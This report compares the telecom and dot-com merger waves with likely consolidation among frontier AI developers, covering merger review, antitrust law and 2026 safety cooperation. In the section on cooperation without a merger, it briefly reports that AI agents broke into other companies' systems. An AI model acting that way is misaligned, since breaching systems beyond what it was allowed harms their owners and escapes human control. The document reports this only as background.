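On 1 April 1996, less than two months after the Act, the Texas-based Bell company SBC agreed to buy Pacific Telesis, the Bell in California. The Christian Science Monitor's *Baby Bells Strive to Thrive In New Era for Industry* reported that it was unclear whether more Bell mergers would follow, because Bell Atlantic and NYNEX could not agree on a price. Those two companies announced a deal on 22 April.

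| Buyer | Company bought | Agreed | Completed | Value when agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | Pacific Telesis | April 1996 | April 1997 | About $17 billion |
| Bell Atlantic | NYNEX | April 1996 | August 1997 | $23 billion |
| SBC | Ameritech | May 1998 | October 1999 | About $62 billion |
| Bell Atlantic | GTE | July 1998 | June 2000 | $52 billion |
| Qwest | US West | July 1999 | June 2000 | About $35 billion |

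Four of these five targets were Bells. The fifth, GTE, was the largest local telephone company outside the Bell system, and Bell Atlantic renamed itself Verizon after buying it. The number of Bells fell from seven to four in just over four years.

The first two mergers came sooner after deregulation than the one to six years in Soegiharto's list of industries, so a forecaster relying on that range would have missed them. NYNEX and Bell Atlantic had reportedly been talking for months before their deal, so they were probably preparing for the Act while Congress was still debating it.

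These mergers do little to show which theory of why companies combine is right, because several of the proposed causes were present at once. The Act was a shock to the industry, credit was easy, and the buyers paid almost entirely in shares when share prices were high. Martynova and Renneboog date the start of the economy-wide merger wave to 1993, so the Bells also joined a boom already under way.

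The Bells served different regions, which made their mergers easier to approve. A household in New York could not choose between NYNEX and Bell Atlantic before they merged, so the merger did not reduce its options. Approval was still slow. Verizon reports that the merger of Bell Atlantic and GTE needed approval from 27 state commissions and the FCC, and took nearly two years to close.

### The fibre glut

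Several newer companies, including Qwest, Level 3 and Global Crossing, borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable between cities. Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a figure associated with WorldCom's internet division. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. In 1998 two AT&T researchers, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, estimated that it was doubling about once a year, which would mean eightfold growth in three years.

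Capacity also grew faster than the length of cable, because engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one strand of fibre, each with its own signal. An existing cable could therefore carry far more traffic with new equipment at its ends. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and notes that market forecasts became very uncertain and very inaccurate.

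When traffic fell short, long-distance carriers spent more on marketing and cut their prices to win customers, according to an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They gained volume, but their revenue did not cover operating costs and the debt on their networks. Railroads had done the same in the 1870s.

Telecom companies owed about $650 billion by the time the shakeout began and had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. The Economic Policy Institute, an American research group, found that local carriers' capital spending fell by about half from its peak in 2000. It estimates that telecom companies lost about $2 trillion in market value during the slump.

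### WorldCom's purchases

WorldCom began in Mississippi in 1983 as a small company that resold long-distance calls. Under its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, it bought dozens of companies, mostly with its own shares. In 1996 it agreed to buy MFS, which owned a large part of the internet backbone, the network of main lines that carries traffic between internet providers.

In 1997 WorldCom outbid the British company BT for MCI, which had more than twice WorldCom's revenue. GTE, which had also wanted to buy MCI, sued to stop the $38 billion merger, arguing that the combined company would own 40–60% of the internet backbone. Regulators allowed the merger in 1998 after MCI agreed to sell its internet business.

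In October 1999, WorldCom agreed to buy Sprint for about $115 billion in shares, the largest takeover proposed up to that time. The US government sued to block it on 27 June 2000, and the European Commission prohibited it the next day. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues to Block WorldCom's Acquisition of Sprint* (2000) gives market shares that can be used to calculate the rise in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI).

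| Market | WorldCom's share | Sprint's share | Rise in the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet backbone traffic | 37% | 16% | 1,184 |
| Long-distance service to homes | 19% | 8% | 304 |

Both increases were well above 100 points, the threshold for a suspicious merger in the guidelines of the time and again in those of 2023. AT&T, WorldCom and Sprint together served about 80% of homes, so AT&T alone served about 53%. According to the backbone figures, WorldCom had become the largest owner despite the sale of MCI's internet business.

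On 13 July 2000, WorldCom (2000) announced that the companies had rejected the government's conditions and ended the merger. Its share price was already falling, and it had no large companies left that it could buy. Managers started recording the fees it paid to other carriers as investments, which made its profits look higher. The company disclosed $3.8 billion of such entries in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy protection on 21 July with more than $100 billion of assets, the largest American bankruptcy up to then.

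The two authorities acted to protect customers, but they probably helped Sprint's shareholders more, who would otherwise have received WorldCom shares. Sprint stayed independent for years afterwards.

### Buying the wreckage

From 1996 to 2000, healthy companies merged at high prices, paid mostly in shares. The purchases of 2001–2003 were much smaller, and the sellers were usually creditors or a bankruptcy court.

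| Company | Bankruptcy filing | What it had cost | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winstar | April 2001 | About $5 billion of assets on its books | IDT, a phone-card company, bought most of it for about $43 million |
| Covad | August 2001 | $1.4 billion of debt | Bondholders took 19 cents on the dollar and 15% of the company |
| Global Crossing | January 2002 | About $12 billion of debt | A Singaporean state-backed company bought 61.5% for $250 million |
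| Genuity | November 2002 | Investors paid $1.9 billion for shares in 2000 | Level 3 agreed to pay at most $242 million for its business |

Covad sold fast internet connections over rented telephone lines. eWeek's *DSL Failures Illustrate Telecom Act Problems* (2001) describes it as the last of three nationwide wholesalers of that service. Its bondholders received about $266 million for $1.4 billion of claims, and Covad kept operating. Genuity, the backbone business that GTE had to separate before merging with Bell Atlantic, lost almost all of its value in under three years.

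None of these buyers was one of the giants. The purchases reduced the price of the networks far more than the number of networks. A carrier that emerged from bankruptcy owed much less, so it could charge less than a solvent rival still paying interest on the debt for its cables. The bankruptcies therefore prolonged the price war, as receiverships had among the railroads.

### Two giants

The last large mergers came in 2005 and 2006, when the Bells bought the long-distance companies that Congress had expected to compete with them under the 1996 Act.

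SBC agreed to buy its former parent, AT&T, for about $16 billion in January 2005 and took the AT&T name. Two weeks later, Verizon agreed to buy WorldCom, which had renamed itself MCI after leaving bankruptcy in 2004. Qwest offered more, but MCI's board chose Verizon, partly because many of MCI's large customers preferred a financially stronger owner. The deal closed on 6 January 2006 at about $8.5 billion. Eight years earlier, WorldCom had agreed to pay $38 billion for the original MCI alone, and the company Verizon bought also included most of WorldCom's other purchases.

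By then the Bells had permission to sell long-distance calls throughout their regions, and many customers wanted one bill for everything. AT&T and MCI needed to rent local lines to offer the same combined service. In 2004 a federal court struck down the rules that let them rent those lines at low prices, and a few months later AT&T stopped looking for new household customers.

In March 2006 the renamed AT&T agreed to buy BellSouth for about $67 billion, and it completed the deal in December. AT&T then owned four of the seven original Bells, and Verizon owned two. Qwest, which owned US West, was much smaller, and another company bought it in 2011.

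If the seven Bells had remained equal in size, their combination into three companies would have raised the group's HHI from 1,429 to 4,286. This increase overstates the effect on local customers, who had never been able to choose between Bells, but understates the effect on long-distance customers because it leaves out the purchases of AT&T and MCI.

| Event | Date | Time since the Act |
|---|---|---|
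| First Bell merger agreed | April 1996 | 2 months |
| Technology shares peak | March 2000 | 4 years |
| WorldCom and Sprint abandon their merger | July 2000 | 4 years 5 months |
| WorldCom files for bankruptcy | July 2002 | 6 years 5 months |
| SBC completes its purchase of AT&T | November 2005 | 9 years 9 months |
| AT&T completes its purchase of BellSouth | December 2006 | 10 years 10 months |

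The industry had two bursts of large mergers, separated by about five years. The crash caused the gap, because buyers could no longer pay with expensive shares and lenders had taken losses. Gugler and colleagues show that share prices and mergers both started to rise again around 2003. The carriers agreed their final deals about two to three years after that recovery, much like the railroads, whose mergers peaked two to four years after the recovery of 1897. But the Bells had been profitable throughout, and the court ruling of 2004 may explain the timing of the AT&T and MCI deals better than the recovery does.

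The carriers' mergers also fit the idea that buyers race for scarce targets. WorldCom beat BT in the contest to buy MCI in 1997. Qwest beat Global Crossing to US West in 1999, and it nearly beat Verizon to MCI in 2005.

### AOL and Time Warner

The best-known merger of the boom combined America Online (AOL) with Time Warner, a much older media business. AOL sold dial-up internet access to about 20 million subscribers. Time Warner owned CNN, HBO, Warner Bros., a magazine group and one of the largest cable networks in the country. AOL accounted for less than a fifth of the combined revenue, but investors valued it at about twice as much as Time Warner.

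Gugler and colleagues show how optimistic investors were. If a company's profits grow at a rate g forever and investors want a yearly return of k, its shares should sell for 1/(k − g) times its earnings. At the peak of the boom, the average price-to-earnings ratio passed 40. If k is 12%, the long-run average return on shares, a ratio of 40 requires profits to grow by 9.5% a year forever, more than four times their average growth rate between 1928 and 2004.

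The companies announced their merger on 10 January 2000, on these terms:

1. Each AOL share became one share in a new company, AOL Time Warner. Each Time Warner share became 1.5 shares.
2. AOL's shares had closed at $73.75 before the announcement, so the offer was worth about $110.60 for each Time Warner share. Time Warner's shares had closed at $64.75, which made the premium 71%.
3. AOL's shareholders received 55% of the new company and Time Warner's received 45%. AOL had accounted for about 66% of the two companies' joint market value, so its shareholders gave up 11 percentage points to get the deal.
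4. The exchange ratio was fixed. Nothing in the terms compensated Time Warner's shareholders if AOL's share price fell before completion.

The offer was worth about $165 billion on the day it was announced. American authorities took a year to approve it, and their conditions included opening Time Warner's cable lines to rival internet providers. By the time the deal closed on 11 January 2001, AOL's shares had lost more than a third of their value, and Time Warner's shareholders bore the full effect of that fall.

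A buyer that pays more than the fair value of a company's separate assets records the difference as goodwill. If the business later turns out to be worth less, the buyer has to reduce the goodwill and report a loss. AOL Time Warner wrote off $54 billion early in 2002 after an accounting rule changed, and another $45.5 billion at the end of the year, mostly for the AOL division. Its net loss for 2002 was $98.7 billion, the largest any American company had reported.

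The write-offs used no cash in 2002 because the company had paid in shares two years before. They belatedly recorded how far the prices of January 2000 had exceeded the value of the businesses. Customers were also leaving dial-up for faster connections, which would have hurt AOL even without the merger.

AOL's merger with Time Warner is close to a textbook example of paying with overpriced shares. AOL's original shareholders exchanged a company that later lost almost all its value for 55% of a group whose film, television and cable businesses kept much of theirs. When Time Warner spun off AOL in December 2009, investors valued it at about $2.5 billion. Verizon bought AOL in 2015 for $4.4 billion.

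AOL's merger with Time Warner shows that the young company can be the buyer, whereas most forecasts about AI involve an old, rich company buying a developer. In 2000 AOL had the higher market value of the two. Its shareholders held the majority of the new company, and its chairman, Steve Case, became chairman. Under the model question about the five leading developers, AOL would probably not have counted as losing its independence in 2001, although within two years it was a troubled division of a media group. The same could happen if OpenAI or Anthropic used its shares to buy a much larger established business.

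### What the buyers' shareholders lost

Economists estimate what a takeover costs the buyer's shareholders by measuring how the buyer's share price moves around the announcement, after adjusting for market-wide movements. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2005) applied this method to American takeovers.

| | 1980s | 1998–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to buyers' shareholders | $7 billion | $240 billion |
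| Loss per dollar spent | 1.6 cents | 12 cents |
| Implied spending on takeovers | About $440 billion | $2 trillion |

Buyers spent nearly five times as much in those four years as in all of the 1980s, and lost more than seven times as much per dollar spent.

A few deals account for the whole loss. Moeller and colleagues identified 87 deals, about 2% of the 4,136 from those years, that each lost the buyer's shareholders at least $1 billion. Losses on those 87 totaled $397 billion, while buyers' shareholders gained about $157 billion on the rest. The buyers in the 87 deals had extremely high valuations before they bid.

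Part of the loss may have had little to do with the mergers. When a company pays with very expensive shares, investors may conclude that its managers consider the shares overpriced, and sell. The buyer's share price then falls because investors value its existing business less. Moeller and colleagues also found that the large deals had negative synergies, meaning that the buyer and target were together worth less after the announcement. But a lower valuation of the buyer's existing business would reduce their combined value too, so this finding does not show how much damage the mergers themselves did.

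The typical deal of 1998–2001 therefore did the buyer no harm, but very large losses on some deals made the average result terrible. Any losses from AI mergers would probably be just as uneven, because a handful of companies have valuations high enough to make a $100 billion purchase.

### How internet start-ups ended

Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and a colleague estimated that people started roughly 50,000 companies to exploit the internet between 1998 and 2002. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006; published 2007) tested the common impression that nearly all of them failed, using a sample of companies that had asked one venture capital fund for money.

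1. They started with 1,142 requests to a fund in the north-eastern United States.
2. They removed 139 businesses that did not depend on the internet for revenue.
3. They removed 205 that never launched, meaning that they never had both a website and something to sell, and ten with incomplete records.
4. They used archived copies of websites and news databases to see which of the remaining 788 were still offering their service in 2004.

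The survival rate was 48%. Companies that had been sold counted as survivors if the buyer kept the service going, but only 57 had been sold.

| Outcome by 2004 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still independent | About 320 | 41% |
| Sold, with the service still running | 57 | 7% |
| Closed | About 410 | 52% |

Seven companies closed for every one that continued under a new owner. Survival would have been 38% if the 205 companies that never launched had counted as failures. The sample may contain more weak companies than the industry did, and the researchers counted 63 firms as closed partly because the owners had blocked access to their archived sites. Both problems would make the study's survival rate too low. CIO Index cites a separate study that found 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses were still active at least two years after share prices reached their low in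 September 2002.

About 14% of the internet start-ups closed in an average year after 1999. Goldfarb and colleagues compare this with earlier shakeouts. Car makers left the industry at 15% a year before 1910 and 21% a year during their shakeout, while tyre makers left at 10% a year, then 30% in 1921. The start-ups were no more likely to close than other young companies.

Survival also had nothing to do with how much venture capital or other private investment a company had raised. Goldfarb and colleagues suspect that the popular strategy of getting big fast, in which a company spent heavily to take a whole market before rivals could, damaged enough companies to cancel the advantage of having money. Investments in the average internet company were almost four times larger by mid-2000 than in early 1996.

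The online grocer Webvan followed this strategy. In 2000 it bought its main rival, HomeGrocer, for about $1.2 billion in shares. Both companies lost money on most orders, and merging did not fix that. Webvan closed in July 2001. FreshDirect, a grocer that grew slowly and only in New York, was still in business when strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* compared it with Webvan.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that too few internet companies started. Founders who believed that only a giant could win did not start a company once a well-funded rival existed, and the companies that did start faced less competition. Something similar may be happening in AI, since a widespread belief that success requires spending on OpenAI's scale would deter newcomers whether or not it is true.

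Financing for internet companies fell sharply within about a year and a half. Investors funded about 50 internet companies a quarter until mid-1998, 490 in the first quarter of 2000, and about 50 again by mid-2002. New commitments to venture funds for internet investment fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The number of venture-backed internet companies that went public fell from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to none in the last quarter of 2000.

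### Sales were common among larger companies

The research firm Webmergers counted sales and failures in a different group, mainly companies with venture backing or a stock-market listing. Its figures appear in two ClickZ reports, *210 Dot-coms Closed in 2000, E-Commerce Leads the Way* and *Is the Dot Com Bust Coming to an End?* (2002), and in Information Age's *Internet tech companies begin to show their worth* (2003).

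| Year | Companies sold | Total price | Companies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Not reported | $87 billion | 210 |
| 2001 | 1,283 | $78 billion | About 560 |
| 2002 | 1,087 | $23.3 billion | 93 in the first half |

In this group, sales outnumbered failures by more than two to one in 2001. The average price fell by more than 60% the next year, and many of the companies sold in 2002 were in financial distress. Webmergers covered all kinds of internet company worldwide, so its counts are not directly comparable with Goldfarb's. The most likely explanation for the gap is that start-ups that never raised much money usually lack the investors, staff and known product that would give them something to sell.

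Failures peaked in early 2001, about a year after share prices did, and had almost stopped by mid-2002. Buyers were still completing about 90 acquisitions a month at that point, so a forecaster who counted only failures would have wrongly concluded that the consolidation was over.

### Why the carriers combined and the start-ups closed

A carrier's network, like a railroad's track, stays useful when its owner fails, and millions of customers keep paying monthly bills while a court sorts out the debts. An internet start-up had some software, a brand and a few dozen employees who could leave at any time, so its creditors often had nothing worth selling.

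The Bells also had the advantage of a protected income. Most households in a region still paid their Bell for a local line, even when the long-distance business was collapsing. This let the Bells wait until the companies they wanted were cheap. Only a handful of internet companies had a comparable income, and most of them were too young to spend much of it on acquisitions.

Size also mattered more to carriers than to internet companies, because combining two sets of customers on one national network saves a lot of money. Selling pet food online and running an auction site share few costs. The internet was a collection of small markets where specialists could survive, like the separate submarkets for lasers.

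Some parts of the internet later became concentrated, mostly without large mergers. Google, which started in 1998, came to dominate web search by growing faster than its rivals, and Amazon grew similarly in online shopping. The companies they overtook shrank, closed or became small divisions of other companies.

### Which industry the frontier developers resemble

| Feature | Long-distance carriers | Internet start-ups | Frontier developers |
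|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before sales | Very large | Usually small | Very large |
| Main source of money | Debt | Sales of shares | Sales of shares, with long commitments to buy computing |
| Useful life of main assets | Decades | Little to resell | Years for chips, months for a model |
| Cost of serving one more customer | Almost nothing | Usually low | Considerable, unless reserved chips are idle |
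| Ease of switching for customers | Easy | Easy | Easy for some, harder for businesses that have adapted to one model |
| What a buyer of a failed firm would get | Network and customers | Brand and a few staff | Researchers, customers and contracts |

The leading AI developers resemble the long-distance carriers in the ways that matter most for consolidation. They spend heavily in advance, sell nationally or worldwide to customers who have a choice, and have no regulation protecting their income. Anthropic and OpenAI are in much the same position as MCI, Sprint and the old AT&T, which each had one main product and had to keep raising money or selling more of it.

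Google and Meta are more like the Bells, because their older businesses would sustain them if the price of AI models collapsed. Amazon and Microsoft also have such businesses, although neither leads in models. The carriers' history suggests that such companies would wait for prices to fall before buying, possibly until several years after a crash. It also suggests that a company selling one product is most vulnerable when customers start wanting it as part of a package, which is how Google already sells its models.

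Frontier AI differs from telecoms in two large ways. AT&T and MCI sold themselves when long-distance revenue was shrinking, while Anthropic's revenue is still growing fast. Fibre was plentiful by 2001, whereas the leading AI developers are still reserving computing years in advance. The comparison would become much stronger if either difference disappeared. Cheaper ways of running models could turn computing that seemed scarce when a developer reserved it into a surplus, just as the technique that put more light through each strand of fibre did for network capacity.

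The telecom industry had $650 billion of debt in 2001, about $1.2 trillion in today's money. Anthropic and OpenAI alone have already committed to buying roughly that much computing. But the telecom carriers had already borrowed and spent their money, while much of the AI developers' commitment is for future years, and suppliers might agree to reduce it.

Smaller AI companies are more like the internet start-ups, especially those whose products run on another company's model. Goldfarb's figures imply that about 12% of such firms close each year in the first five years, and that far more close than are sold. Companies such as Cohere, Mistral and Reflection AI belong with the better-funded start-ups that Webmergers counted, more of which were sold than closed, often for a small fraction of their last valuation.

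## What governments can block or bring about

American and European authorities stopped WorldCom from buying Sprint in June 2000, about nine months after the companies agreed to merge. Competition authorities would examine any merger between leading AI developers in the same way. Governments can also push companies together, a possibility largely missing from theories of merger waves.

### How merger review works

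Large companies usually need approval in several places at once, because authorities care about where companies sell, not only where they have their headquarters.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies notify? | Yes, above a minimum deal size | Yes, above minimum sales | No, but the authority can open a case itself |
| First review | 30 days | 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions | 40 working days |
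| In-depth review | Until the companies supply the documents, plus 30 days | 90 working days, extendable to 125 | 24 weeks, extendable to 32 |
| Who can block the merger? | Usually a judge, after an agency sues | The European Commission | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) |

Most merger reviews end at the first stage. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?* reports that unconditional approvals at that stage took an average of 18 working days in 2025 across the countries it surveyed. If an American agency is worried about a deal, it makes a "second request" for documents and data. Once the companies have complied, the agency can drop the case, settle or sue, according to the FTC's *How Mergers are Reviewed*.

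Serious investigations take much longer than the legal time limits suggest, because the limits often start to run only when the companies have handed over everything requested. American investigations averaged a record 12.3 months in 2025 and 10.8 months in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026*. The law firm Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) gives 9.9 months for the first half of 2026. In-depth European investigations averaged 17.5 months in the first nine months of 2023, according to *DAMITT Q3 2023*.

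These averages leave out most of the time companies spend in court. Three contested technology deals show how long the whole process can take.

| Deal | Agreed | Ended | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia–Arm | September 2020 | February 2022 | 17 | Abandoned |
| Microsoft–Activision | January 2022 | October 2023 | 21 | Completed on changed terms |
| Adobe–Figma | September 2022 | December 2023 | 15 | Abandoned |

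A forecast with a deadline has to allow for these delays. The model question about the five leading developers covers the 24 months to the end of 2028 and counts only completed deals. If companies were equally likely to sign at any time in that period, the share of deals that could finish by the deadline would be as follows.

| Months from signing to completion | Latest signing date | Share that could finish in time |
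|---|---|---|
| 10 | End of February 2028 | 58% |
| 12 | End of December 2027 | 50% |
| 21 | End of March 2027 | 13% |

Some of those deals would also fail. Licence-and-hire deals and company closures usually do not have to wait for merger review, so they make up a larger share of the forecast when the deadline is short.

A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly face a long investigation. Their combined sales are about $29.5 billion a quarter, which would put them above the 30% market share threshold in the American merger guidelines unless all developers together sold more than about $98 billion a quarter.

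American authorities make an exception to merger rules for a company that is about to fail, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy and has looked without success for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. If OpenAI collapsed, Google would have to show that no such buyer was available before it could use this exception to buy it. A cloud company or chipmaker without a leading model would have an easier case.

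The federal antitrust agencies currently prefer to settle merger cases. They reached seven merger settlements in the first half of 2026 and filed no new challenges, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). But states can sue on their own, and Dechert's report on the first quarter describes a court order that stopped two merging companies from combining their operations until a trial. California, where most of the leading developers are based, is one of three states that now require companies to submit copies of their federal merger filings.

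### How authorities have treated AI deals

The UK's CMA has given the clearest answers on whether a partnership or a licence-and-hire deal counts as a merger.

| Deal | Decision | What the CMA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | The small investment was not a merger |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | It was a merger, but did not threaten competition |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small for a review |
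| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence, but had not taken control |

After Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, decided that a team and its know-how can legally be a business, so taking them over can be a merger. It approved the deal because few people in Britain used Inflection's chatbot. The same reasoning could count against a company that hired most of a leading developer's researchers.

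The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger in substance, but had no power to review it. Inflection's European sales were too low, and in September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that member states could not refer a deal to the Commission if they had no power to review it themselves.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had gained shares in the developers' revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The developers had agreed, in return, to spend much of the investment on their partner's computing services. The staff warned that this could make it hard for a developer to change supplier and could show the cloud companies a rival's secrets. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

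In 2025 the Department of Justice was reportedly examining Google's licence-and-hire deal with Character.AI, and in January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said his agency would look at whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review. All the licence-and-hire deals among AI developers still stood in December 2026. A forecaster can treat this route as open to smaller companies, but can't assume it would stay open to OpenAI.

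Governments can also stop a sale on national-security grounds. In the US, a committee called CFIUS reviews foreign purchases, and the president can block them. The UK requires buyers in sensitive sectors, including AI, to notify the government. China used similar powers in April 2026, when its planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based company that started in China and makes AI agents.

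These rules leave few possible buyers for a leading American developer. National-security review makes a sale to a foreign company unlikely, and competition law makes a sale to Google or Meta difficult. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia remain, and each already owns part of at least one developer.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. This will probably have little effect on merger review before 2029, because the president appoints the people who run the agencies that review mergers. Congress can question those officials, set their budgets and change the law, but President Trump can veto a new law.

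The new Congress could still put pressure on particular deals. In 2024, Democratic senators asked the agencies to look into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. Companies that sign a deal in 2028 will also have to guess who will review it after that year's presidential election, which may make them hurry or wait.

New safety laws might affect consolidation more than merger review does. If Congress requires expensive testing, smaller developers will have another fixed cost and another reason to sell or stop training.

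### States that want their suppliers to merge

Governments have sometimes asked companies to combine. In the late 1950s the British government told aircraft makers that a contract for a new bomber would go only to firms willing to work as a group, and several of them formed the British Aircraft Corporation in 1960. In 1993 the American deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told the heads of the main defence contractors that shrinking budgets could not support them all. The Pentagon later reported that the number of main contractors had fallen from 51 to five.

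Both governments had power over these companies because they were the main customer. The railroad plan of 1920 failed partly because the regulator had nothing similar to offer or withhold. AI developers sell mostly to private customers, so an American government that wanted them to merge would need a new law, emergency powers or a lot of money. Even the Pentagon's influence is hard to separate from the economy-wide merger wave of the 1990s.

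### Altman's three endgames

The leaders of AI companies have discussed combining for safety instead of profit. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff about three possible outcomes for AI, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The fullest account is 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, a Chinese summary of that article.

| Proposal | What would happen | Effect on the number of independent developers |
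|---|---|---|
| An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency | An international body would enforce safety standards | None at first, though costly rules could drive out smaller ones |
| The "Demis plan" | The main developers would merge or pool their work in a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply models to the countries taking part | Could fall to one |
| The "Eliezer plan" | One company whose AI could improve itself would use its wealth to deprive rivals of computing | Would fall to one |

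Altman named the plans after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. He favoured the international agency, which he had proposed with two colleagues in 2023. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him calling the takeover by one company "terrible", and he said he had included it only for completeness.

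He also told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which proposal to support. But he said that the agency and the joint laboratory both needed a lot of coordination, and that OpenAI could not risk falling behind in the meantime. His remarks are therefore evidence that people are seriously discussing a merger of the leading developers, but only weak evidence that one will happen.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

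OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and individual agreements would settle the details.

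OpenAI alone decides whether a rival meets the description in its promise. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computing power, and none of it would require a change of ownership. The clause also applies only if another developer is ahead, and several are now so close together that OpenAI could argue it was not behind.

The Charter survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and was still on its website in June 2026. However, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for a rival, as Euronews (2026) noted. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI have triggered its 'Assist Clause'* (2023) once gave a 12% chance that OpenAI would use the clause by 2031, but the forecast later fell to 8%.

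### Cooperation without a merger

By mid-September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already cooperating on safety while remaining separate companies. After AI agents had recently broken into other companies' systems and a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

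| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduce a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from competition law |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 14 September | Altman says that OpenAI will not wait for an exemption |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google |
| 18 September | Four consumers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google |
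| 24 September | The Information reports plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to create an AI standards body modelled on the one that American brokers run to regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would set rules for reporting incidents, support independent testing of models before release and approve auditors. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 but have not agreed whether it should test models itself. 李 adds that they turned to self-regulation after a White House plan stalled, partly because Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected.

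Sharing safety information carries fairly little risk under American competition law. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, pointed out that airlines already do it (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Agreeing to develop AI more slowly is riskier, because a court might regard it as rivals agreeing to supply less.

The consumers' lawsuit, Buist v. Anthropic, tests that point. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. A court might not agree, since the executives could each have decided separately that slowing down was wise.

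Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of requests for both an exemption and regulation. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, whose company would have to follow rules that larger rivals wrote, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse. By contrast, the lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already cooperate more than the argument over exemptions suggests.

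Railroads faced a similar dispute, and turned to mergers after the Supreme Court ruled against their agreements on rates. If courts prevent AI developers from slowing down together, the developers could merge to do it instead. But merger review now happens before a deal closes, so they would face the same officials. An exemption from antitrust law would make a merger less necessary, because developers could coordinate without merging.

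A long pause would also give a misleading answer to the model question, which counts a developer as no longer independent if it releases no new model for twelve months. If all five developers paused for a year, the answer would be yes even though none had merged or failed. The question should therefore exclude pauses that a government orders or that several developers agree to.

### Whether to forecast a state-led merger separately

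A state-led merger merits its own line in a forecast mainly because cheap credit and high share prices would have little to do with it. A serious accident, a war or a sudden lead by China might prompt a government to act within months, as the American government did when it took over the railroads in December 1917, less than nine months after entering the First World War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 report, treats a national project run by the American government as one of four main scenarios for advanced AI. The White House has also begun to set up a system for overseeing the most advanced developers.

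A state-led merger could also combine all the leading developers at once, whereas commercial mergers would probably join two at a time. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that at least one of the five loses its independence through a commercial deal at 10%, and the chance of a state-led merger of all five at 1%. If the two events are statistically independent, the chance of either is 10.9%, so the state-led path adds little. But the chance that commercial mergers combine all five might be only 0.1%, in which case the state-led path would account for nearly all of the probability that they end up in one organisation.

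Even 1% seems too high for the next two years. No government is known to have merged AI developers. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), so it is unlikely to approve something much closer to a monopoly. OpenAI and Anthropic could not complete even a deal to test each other's models, which collapsed after reaching the contract stage (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*).

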